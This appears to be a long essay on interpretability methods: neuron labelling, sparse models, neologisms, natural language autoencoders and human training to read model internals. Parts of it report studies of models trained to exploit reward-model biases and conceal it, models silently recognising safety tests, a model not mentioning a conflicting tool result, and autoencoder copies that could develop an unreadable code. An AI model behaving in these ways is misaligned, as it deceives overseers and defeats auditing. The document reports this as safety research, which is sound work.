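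Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right. Take the two-neuron network that computes |x|. The first neuron responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones, so every neuron has exactly one job and a short, accurate name. Now change the sign of the second neuron's output weight:

```
ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|
ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x
```

Names that describe what activates each neuron can still fit perfectly when the network computes something different. They don't show what the network does with the activations, and figuring that out may be most of the work of understanding a large model.

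Nanda also has an older reason to be unimpressed. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. Readable neurons would remove one obstacle to reverse-engineering, but they wouldn't show that it is the best way to make AI safer.

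Cammarata has conceded part of this. He told *MIT Technology Review* that some people had taken his claims too far, that the good news was not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The last point matters most for premise 2, because if the model's computation depends mainly on combinations that nobody has named, symbols for single neurons will be accurate but of limited use.

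### What a neuron contributes

Researchers can study a neuron's output as well as what activates it. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the running total between layers. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied these output vectors in open models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They put the vectors into words using the Jacobian lens, a method for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

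Their main example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both when the model is asked about a password-cracking program and when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of the neuron, based on what activates it, doesn't mention John. The neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated topics, but its effect on the output is simple.

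Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This second result may be more useful for a notation, because if a vector meant "John" in one layer and "seven" in the next, readers would need a new dictionary for every layer.

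The 1% counts only unrelated contributions made at the same moment, so a neuron that served different purposes on different occasions would not necessarily be counted. The result also depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, point out that the lens averages over many positions in the text and that very noisy positions can corrupt the average. Because the lens gives its readings as tokens, it is best suited to contributions that a word can describe. A neuron that adjusted something that has no name, such as how two later heads divide their attention, would be harder to judge.

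Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still read them, but no single neuron represents "John wrote the fourth Gospel" for a symbol to name.

Superposition would remain even if every neuron were perfectly clean, because neurons far outnumber the entries of the running total. A space with 5,000 dimensions has room for only 5,000 directions at right angles. If half a million neurons write to it, their output vectors have to overlap, and part of what one neuron adds will affect later layers as if it were a small amount of something else. Cammarata could therefore be right about neurons while superposition remains a good description of the vector between the layers. A notation with a symbol for each neuron would still need to show which connections between neurons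 are real and which are interference.

Neurons are already good enough for some practical purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by reading what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in deliberately altered models. These tests are fairer than asking whether a label sounds right, because a wrong label would have led to the wrong neuron.

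### A readable vocabulary of a million symbols

Naming every part may still leave the whole too large to grasp. A forum study by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model needs for a single token. It covered 23 open models and allowed each the same 2.9% rise in loss as Tigges and colleagues had found. As ordinary models in a family get larger, they need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

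| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons behind a single token falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grows 36-fold. In the largest model, that share is still 286,000 neurons, which form about 41 billion pairs. Reading one label per neuron, at one label per second, would take more than three days. The largest model has about 1.3 million neurons in all, so a symbol for each would make a vocabulary about thirty times as large as that of an English-speaking adult, who knows perhaps 40,000 words.

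These numbers are an upper limit on what a reader needs for most questions. A model uses its neurons for grammar, style, topic and everything else that affects the next token, and a person who wants to know why it answered "Austin" can ignore most of them. The circuits of Arora and colleagues are evidence that some behaviours involve far fewer neurons. But a question such as "does this model ever deceive its users?" covers all of the model's behaviour, and nobody knows in advance which neurons can be ignored.

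The study also questions how clean Goodfire's model is. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched the neurons in the expert that processes every token. If those neurons are counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens among its experts. When a standard clustering algorithm sorted the same tokens, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

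Larger units, like a chess master's chunks, would help if the same groups of neurons recur. Tigges and colleagues show that single neurons have a few recurring roles, but there is little evidence so far on whether groups of neurons recur.

### Training networks to have simple parts

Researchers can also change the network itself to make it easier to read, rather than look for a notation that suits it. OpenAI tried this in November 2025 with weight-sparse transformers. Training forced nearly all of the weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron connected to only a few others. The researchers then removed everything the model didn't need for simple tasks in Python code. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

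One circuit decides whether a nested list should end with one closing bracket or two. The model marks every opening bracket with a number, and an attention head averages this number over the text so far. A higher average means deeper nesting. With made-up but simple numbers:

```
1 opening bracket in 10 tokens     1/10 = 0.10    close one
2 opening brackets in 10 tokens    2/10 = 0.20    close two
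2 opening brackets in 40 tokens    2/40 = 0.05    close one (wrong)
```

Anyone who understands the average can predict that a long list will make the model close too few brackets, and the researchers found that it did. Premise 2 requires results like this, in which a short description correctly predicts behaviour outside the examples it came from.

At a given size, a model with more zero weights predicts text less well. Larger models make up some of the loss, but the researchers could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing the simple circuits. Qwen3-32B has roughly a thousand times as many weights. The researchers estimate that a weight-sparse model needs a hundred to a thousand times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, so companies are unlikely to build their main products this way.

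Cammarata's image networks suggest that readable parts need not always take so many resources to produce. Their neurons became easier to interpret as a side effect of changes engineers made to help deep layers learn better. But those changes made individual neurons easier to name, while OpenAI's reduced the number of connections between neurons, a part of the problem that naming does not address.

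Another limitation is that studying a sparse model helps explain an existing model only if both do the task in the same way. The OpenAI researchers began to address this by training sparse models together with maps that convert between their activations and those of an ordinary model, so that a change to a readable part of the sparse model corresponds to a change in the ordinary one. They described their results as preliminary.

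## New words for machine concepts, or translation into ordinary language

Researchers usually name the parts of a neural network in everyday language. Goodfire's AI agents described neurons in plain English, and GPT-4 did the same for neurons in GPT-2. This works only if English can express what a network represents. Some researchers doubt that it can and want people to coin new words for the concepts networks use. Others have built translators that turn activations into ordinary prose, which might make new words, and new notation generally, unnecessary.

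### The argument for neologisms

Three researchers at Google DeepMind, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), argue for new words, or neologisms, in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, so each has concepts the other lacks. Their example is move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its second game of Go against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and AlphaGo won the game. The program may have followed some general pattern, but nobody has worked out what it was. People can still learn some machine concepts, as chess grandmasters have from the program AlphaZero.

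They next argue that a word needs the right amount of detail to last. "Doomscrolling" has it, but a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific to reuse, and "thing" conveys almost nothing. Similarly, a full list of weights is too detailed, while "AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position" is too vague to help anyone control the program.

New words may also keep researchers from reading human concepts into a network. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron whose activation roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would rather write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that the neuron's concept probably differs from the human one. The neuron for cats and cars supports their worry, because familiar categories kept people from noticing the V shape. But once someone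 noticed it, a few English words were enough to describe it.

They answer four rival views:

- Larger models will come to share human concepts by themselves. They reply that the gap will widen as models surpass people, and that a meaningless change to one word of a prompt can still change a model's answer drastically.
- Existing words are enough, if the description is long enough. They reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. With the word "house", people can also make "houseboat" and "courthouse".
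- A complete map of a model's circuits would explain it. They reply that such maps don't scale, and that biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system without understanding the worm.
- Abstraction only loses information. They reply that nobody wants an explanation at the level of atoms.

In the second reply, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, so their case for new words rests on the words being easier to use than the descriptions. In Simon's terms, a new word and a long description could be informationally equivalent without being computationally equivalent. Ease of use is still a serious advantage, as al-Khwārizmī's algebra in words showed, but a translator that wrote short, clear descriptions would remove much of it.

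### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim teach a model a new word by training an embedding for it, the vector that represents a token when it enters the model:

1. They add the word to the vocabulary and give it an embedding of its own.
2. They write prompts that contain the word, each with one response that shows the intended concept and one that doesn't.
3. They adjust the new embedding, and nothing else, until the model favours the first kind of response.

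Because the rest of the model stays fixed, it behaves exactly as before whenever nobody uses the word.

In one experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is at least 600 words". Gemma, a Google model, never met the length requirements when the request used "ensure", but met them much more often when it used the new word.

Another new word stood for variety. The task was to find a number between 1 and 9 by repeated guessing. Ten random guesses have a 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 69% chance of including the number. Gemma strongly prefers 5 and 7, so even with a hundred guesses it found the number only about 20% of the time, close to the 2/9 chance that the number is 5 or 7. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied and sharply raised its success rate.

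Both words convey a human concept to a machine. To convey a machine's concept to humans, the researchers trained a word for "good" on pairs of responses that Gemma itself had scored high and low. When they used the word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma scored the answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" answers. One "not good" answer was a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds. Gemma's training had never combined the word with "not", so the word works in new sentences. But people learn what the word means to Gemma by reading the responses, and they could have read Gemma's highest- and lowest-scoring responses without the new word.

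Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim count a new word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful, such as an instruction that the model follows. They acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept doesn't amount to understanding it, so a word can meet their standard even if the person using it doesn't understand the concept.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried to bridge this gap by asking the model what its new words meant. In what they call plug-in evaluation, they then replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's description, or a synonym it had suggested, and measured whether the behaviour stayed the same. The table shows how much of the gap between ordinary answers and the training examples each version closed. For instance, the model's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the one-sentence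 training examples averaged 1.2, so answers of 22 sentences would close half the gap.

| What the word asks for | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

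The long descriptions did nearly as well as the new words, which supports the view that existing language is enough. However, people had chosen these concepts and could already describe them, so the experiment doesn't test the claim about concepts that humans lack. A better candidate is a word that Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained to elicit answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability. It worked 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt containing five examples. A person can use this word without knowing what such answers have in common.

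The synonyms were stranger. In an informal test, the model offered "lack" as a synonym for the new word for one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the model's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened the answers of a different Google model. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. For the short-answer word, the model suggested "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". These look like synonyms of "accurate", the word whose embedding the researchers started training from. "Precise" still closed 48% of the gap, but it would mislead anyone who read it as a definition of "short".

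### How a natural language autoencoder works

The most ambitious translators so far are natural language autoencoders. Researchers at Anthropic introduced them in May 2026, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the method. Like a sparse autoencoder, the system compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a piece of English text:

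1. The researchers take the activation vector h at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. The verbaliser, a copy of the same model, receives h where it would normally receive a word's embedding. It writes a few short paragraphs, up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that ends at the chosen layer, reads only this text and produces a vector ĥ.
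4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the loss, which is the average squared distance between h and ĥ.

The reconstructor learns directly from the difference between the two vectors. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, with higher rewards for texts that lead to better reconstructions.

The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained, which compares the loss with that of a system that ignores the text and always guesses the average activation. Here is a made-up case with two entries, where h is (0.6, 0.8), the average activation is (0, 0) and the reconstruction is (0, 1):

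```
error of the reconstruction:   0.6² + (−0.2)²  = 0.40
error of the average:          0.6² + 0.8²     = 1.00
fraction explained:            1 − 0.40/1.00   = 0.6
```

Plain copies of the model made poor starting points because the verbaliser had never been given an activation in place of a word, so it wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's written guesses about what a language model would be thinking about at the end of various text snippets. This brought the fraction explained to 0.3–0.4. Further training on the reconstruction task raised it to 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models.

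In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The verbaliser's text for the line break already mentions a rabbit. To test whether this reflected a plan, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house" in the text. They passed both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one vector from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. The edit worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common as endings. Some of the other completions were garbled.

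This is close to what a notation should allow, since someone edited the text and correctly predicted what would change in the model. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", and adding its vector might make that word more likely whether or not the model plans its rhymes.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text and added the resulting difference, odd answers became much more common, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. But the model's behaviour in this setting is fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

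### Why the text need not mean what it says

The verbaliser also generates invented details, which researchers call confabulation. Its text about the couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' texts either contradicted the source passage or had no support in it. Some unsupported claims could still be true of the model, such as a claim about its plan for the next line, but many were plain errors. For a passage about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one text gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

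Yet a second AI model, given only the texts, could pick the true continuation of the passage from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The wrong names may help explain how the texts can be both false and informative. "Gellell" and "Ellzell" resemble "Grizzell", so they could help the reconstructor find the right vector.

The reconstruction loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. If the verbaliser and reconstructor both swapped the meanings of "rabbit" and "senator", every reconstruction would be as accurate as before, but the text for the couplet would describe a plan to rhyme with "senator". The two copies could also develop a code that no human can read. In some early runs without the preliminary training, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The preliminary training and a penalty for drifting too far from the resulting style keep the text in normal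 English.

So far, the texts don't seem to hide information in a secret code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. At least some of these changes should have destroyed information stored in such a code.

A description in ordinary English can still be wrong about the model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the example of a description of an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation, in which case the second part could be false or missing without affecting the score. Šekrst and Geld compare this to calling Texas "the Lone Star State", which identifies the state but doesn't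 explain how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that a claim's truth affects the score. Deleting a true claim about the source text hurt reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on a related topic also hurt more than deleting one on an unrelated topic, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the text. All the claims were about the source text, so the test doesn't show whether claims about the model's reasoning are accurate. Šekrst and Geld are right that a good reconstruction can't show this either. Their objection is weaker against the rhyme and reward experiments, which tested a prediction about the model's behaviour.

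More training may not solve the problem. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate in theirs. Lek and colleagues also found that the loss can fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The text "horizontal" rules out two of the four possibilities, but the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four, so a reconstructor that has to give one answer does no better with this text than without it. Lek and colleagues changed the training so that the text has to help recover the activation from a noisy version of it. This kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported claims, but did not eliminate them.

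### Word lists and direct questions

The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to interpret what neurons contribute, gives a list of words instead of prose. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, explains the calculation. For each layer, the lens measures how a tiny change in the activation would change the model's final vector at the same position and later ones, then averages this over a thousand texts to get one matrix. Multiplying an activation by that matrix and applying the model's usual output step gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation generally inclines the model to say, now or later.

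The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. As the model wrote "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in later layers and then "seven" in still later ones. Neel Nanda has replicated some of the paper's findings on an open model, in one of the accompanying commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

The lens takes little compute and leaves less room for fabrication than a language model writing prose. But it can only name concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" comes out as two separate words. It also doesn't show how words relate to each other, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe counting one spider's legs or a story about eight spiders. The words it finds account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey have since made the lens more reliable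 by sorting activations into clusters and discarding the clusters that give poor readings.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take in activations together with a question, such as whether a review is positive, and answer in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles and tested them on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. But it often gives wrong answers and doesn't indicate which answers are uncertain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift the scores of their own oracles by ten percentage points, and that a question can lead an oracle to invent an answer that fits it.

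It is also hard to tell whether an oracle is reading the model's thoughts or just its input. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that in some earlier tests of such methods, the verbalising model could do just as well with the input text and no activations. The secret-word test largely avoids this problem, because the word isn't in the prompt.

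### What gets lost in prose

Even with a perfect translator, people would still need notation, because the translator would answer only some of their questions. A natural language autoencoder describes what one activation represents at one layer, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it can't show how representations combine across layers or which algorithm the model uses. Labels for single neurons can't show these things either.

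Prose is also less exact. The verbaliser's output is partly random, so the same activation produces a different text each time. A text may mention a rabbit without indicating whether the plan is strong or barely present. In an attribution graph, each contribution is a number that a reader can subtract from the total. The reconstructor allows a kind of subtraction between texts, as in the rhyme experiment, but this requires a large network and produces another unreadable vector.

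These texts are also harder to check. The reconstruction score applies to the whole text, so a mostly true text and one full of invented names could both score 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried scoring individual claims by deleting them, but found this too noisy to be more than a weak test. Readers can find a mistake in a written multiplication by checking each step, but they usually can't locate one in these texts unless it is in a claim about the source passage.

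Translations are also long. At 500 tokens for each activation, a transcript of 10,000 tokens would produce five million tokens of explanation for a single layer. A person reading at normal speed would need roughly 250 hours to get through them. Another AI system can search or summarise the texts, but any errors it makes add to the verbaliser's.

None of this shows that people need new words. The texts leave between 20% and 40% of the variance unexplained, and that remainder might include concepts that English can't express, but it might equally be grammar, noise or things the verbaliser hasn't yet learned to describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information can't be put into words. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it. A new word would help here only if somebody could first find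 the concept and then teach people to recognise it.

### Useful mistakes

Supporters of translation can reply that auditors don't need exact text to learn something from it. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's texts suggested that the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker early on, from very slight cues. This was enough to make the researchers suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and they found such examples when they looked.

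Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more controlled test. The researchers trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Without access to the model's training data, AI auditors discovered the motive between 12% and 15% of the time with an autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time with other tools. Because the auditors were AI systems, the test doesn't show how well people would do with the same texts.

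Anthropic advises people to read the texts for recurring themes instead of relying on single claims, and to confirm findings by other methods. Šekrst and Geld object that other methods are least available where auditors most need them, such as when a model may have a secret goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this difficulty when the texts suggested that Claude often recognised safety tests without saying so. They couldn't observe the model's belief, so they made the test prompts more realistic and checked whether signs of recognition became rarer, which they generally did. Šekrst and Geld reply that the texts could reflect how artificial a prompt looks rather than a belief about being tested.

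Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, designed tests with known answers. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess a writer's age or native language, or the period a book dates from. For almost every wording of the question, the model guessed better from translations of a few of its own activations than from the document itself. The translations evidently brought out knowledge that the model didn't use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the document, did far better than Qwen3-8B did with either, so these tests leave little for a translation to add in a stronger model.

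The texts were less helpful with questions about causes. In another test, a judge had to tell from the text whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen3-8B to answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. Scores rose early in training and then stopped improving, even when the verbaliser received activations from many layers. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They also rewarded the verbaliser for making true claims about the source text. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the claims more accurate, but doing it for longer made the texts vague and hedged.

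Translation and notation can also work together. In one audit, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbaliser's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool ran and outweighed the feature for the tool's 92.

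## How people could be trained to read model internals, and how to test them

Premise 3 is that people can learn to read a notation for networks at an affordable cost. Nobody has yet trained a large group of people to read such a notation, so most of the evidence comes from other displays. The most instructive is the speech spectrogram, which some experts once thought nobody would learn to read.

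### Speech as a picture

A spectrogram is a picture of recorded speech. Time runs from left to right and frequency from bottom to top, and a darker spot means more energy at that moment and frequency. In 1943, researchers at Bell Laboratories began teaching people to read spectrograms, hoping that deaf people could use them to follow speech. Gabrys reports in *Difficulty in Learning to Read Speech Spectrograms* that the Bell learners picked up about four words per hour, and that the words they already knew didn't help them learn new ones. At that rate, learning 10,000 words would take 2,500 hours and cover only one speaker.

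In 1968 Alvin Liberman and colleagues offered an explanation for why speech spectrograms are hard to read. People pronounce a sound differently depending on the sounds around it, so a vowel looks different after d than after g. Part of the evidence for the d is therefore in the vowel, although the two look separate in the spectrogram. The researchers thought the eye could not overcome this problem, and wrote that "no amount of training will cause an appropriate speech decoder to develop".

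Victor Zue, a speech researcher, practised reading spectrograms for an hour a day over several years, about 2,000 hours in total. In 1980 Cole, Rudnicky, Zue and Reddy reported how well he could label the individual sounds in sentences he had not seen before. He could give up to three labels per sound, and one of them matched at least one of three trained phoneticians more than 85% of the time, according to Lamel (1988), in *Formalizing Knowledge Used in Spectrogram Reading*. That scoring is generous, and a second account from the same year, covering 23 utterances by two men, puts the accuracy of his first choice alone at 67%. But the phoneticians agreed with one another only about 85% of the time.

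Lamel shows how a trained reader works through the picture of an unknown word. The word starts with a burst of sound, and the vocal cords begin to vibrate only about 90 milliseconds later, so the first sound is probably p, t or k. The burst has its energy around 1,600 hertz and at almost three times that frequency, which is typical of sounds made at the back of the mouth, so the reader identifies it as a k. A nasal sound further on could be n, ng or m, in that order of likelihood, and a later consonant could be g or k. The reader continues like this to the end and leaves several sounds undecided, but "consequence" is the only word in a 20,000-word dictionary that fits the remaining possibilities.

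### How well Zue's skill transferred

Zue worked out the rules he was using and taught them to others. According to Gabrys, Zue's students needed 40 hours of practice, a fiftieth of the time Zue had spent. The first class, in 1978, had five graduate students. A year later another researcher, Stephanie Seneff, labelled 49 sentences, discussing each one with Zue afterwards, and quickly became faster and more accurate. MIT later offered a one-week course.

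Forty hours probably didn't make anyone as good as Zue. The most careful test used five readers with far more practice, between 300 and 700 hours for four of them and over 3,000 for the fifth. Lamel showed them spectrograms of consonants such as b and k, cut from sentences spoken by 299 people, with only the neighbouring sounds included so that the readers couldn't guess the word. On average they were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the context, where guessing would have been right at most 17% of the time. Ordinary people who heard the same snippets did clearly better, at 85% to 97%, but the readers had learned a skill that had been thought impossible.

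Novices who learn whole words can also transfer some of what they learn. In 1984 Greene, Pisoni and Carrell taught untrained people to recognise spectrograms of 50 words by one speaker, adding four words at a time over 22 sessions. The learners then recognised 91.3% of a new list of words by the same speaker, and 76% of the original words when someone else said them. We should expect a similar gap when people learn to read networks, with students doing better on new prompts for a familiar network than on a network they have never seen. Premise 3 needs to be tested on unfamiliar networks.

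Gabrys also tested Liberman's explanation, using artificial spectrograms in which some consonants differed only in how they bent the neighbouring vowel. Cues were harder to discover if they were inconspicuous or lay outside the apparent object. But a cue that is hard to discover can be easy to use once someone points it out. Gabrys cites sorting day-old chicks by sex, which people reportedly took years to learn by trial and error until Biederman and Shiffrar reduced it to a simple rule about a contour. If reading a network is similar, the time the first experts need is a poor predictor of how long their students will need.

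But rules may not be enough. Lamel tried to write the readers' knowledge into a computer program and found it much harder than expected, mainly because people seem to use more knowledge than they can express, even when asked to explain their reasoning. So besides rules, a course should include plenty of practice with answers.

Spectrogram readers also had two advantages that readers of networks lack. They already knew the language, including which sounds can follow one another in English. They also had a list of its sounds, which linguists had compiled long before anyone drew a spectrogram, so Zue knew what to look for and could check his answers by listening. Researchers still disagree about what an equivalent list for a network should contain.

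### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

An experiment in chess comes closer, because the concepts came from inside a network and nobody had a list of them. AlphaZero combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search procedure that explores possible continuations. It learned by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people might lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

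They looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Such positions are likely to involve something the program learned late. For each of these positions, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had considered. They then calculated a direction in activation space, with as few nonzero entries as possible, that separates the two at every step. Here is one step with made-up numbers:

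```
direction           (1, 0, −1)
chosen line         (3, 5,  1)     3 − 1 = 2
rejected line       (2, 6,  2)     2 − 2 = 0
```

This procedure produces many directions, most of them useless for teaching. Some apply to a single position, and others represent things that every chess player knows. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters:

1. *Teachable.* They collected other positions in which the same direction separated the better line from the worse one. Then they took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
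2. *New.* They tried to rebuild each direction from patterns of activation in AlphaZero's own games, and separately from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This eliminated another 27.1% of those remaining.

Out of 10,000 candidates, about 240 would survive the first filter and 175 the second. The second filter is weaker because it shows only that a direction is less typical of positions from human games, not that no human has the idea. The grandmasters' comments give a little evidence that the ideas are new to people, since they called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural".

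Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The grandmasters received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
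| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be up to 2.7 times its standard error, so it is probably not luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

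A bigger problem is that there was no control group. The puzzles in the last phase might have been easier by chance, although the researchers assigned them at random. Or the grandmasters may have learned only to expect strange answers, and so stopped playing the natural move. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but consider it less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time. They did use a control with the AI student, and found that positions chosen for a concept helped it more than random positions from AlphaZero's games. They could have tested the same thing in people by having a second group of grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, although more world champions would be hard to find.

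It is also hard to say what the grandmasters learned. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop so that Black pushes a pawn to drive it away. The bishop then retreats to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn push weakens Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. In another puzzle for the same concept, White improves the position of the queen and later gives up a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

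The grandmasters never saw an activation. They got better at predicting which move the network would choose, and in that limited sense it became more legible to them. They couldn't have said which parts of it produce the move, or what would happen if someone switched a part off. The study therefore supports the hope that people can learn a machine's concepts, but we learn little from it about whether they can learn to read a notation for its internals.

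### Where the puzzles would come from

Been Kim, who worked on the AlphaZero study, now researches how to teach people some of what networks have learned. *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an excerpt from a book by Grace Huckins, reports that Kim draws on the educational idea of a "zone of proximal development", the things a learner can do with help but not yet alone. Kim says she wants her young children to become experts in something and to keep the satisfaction of deep understanding.

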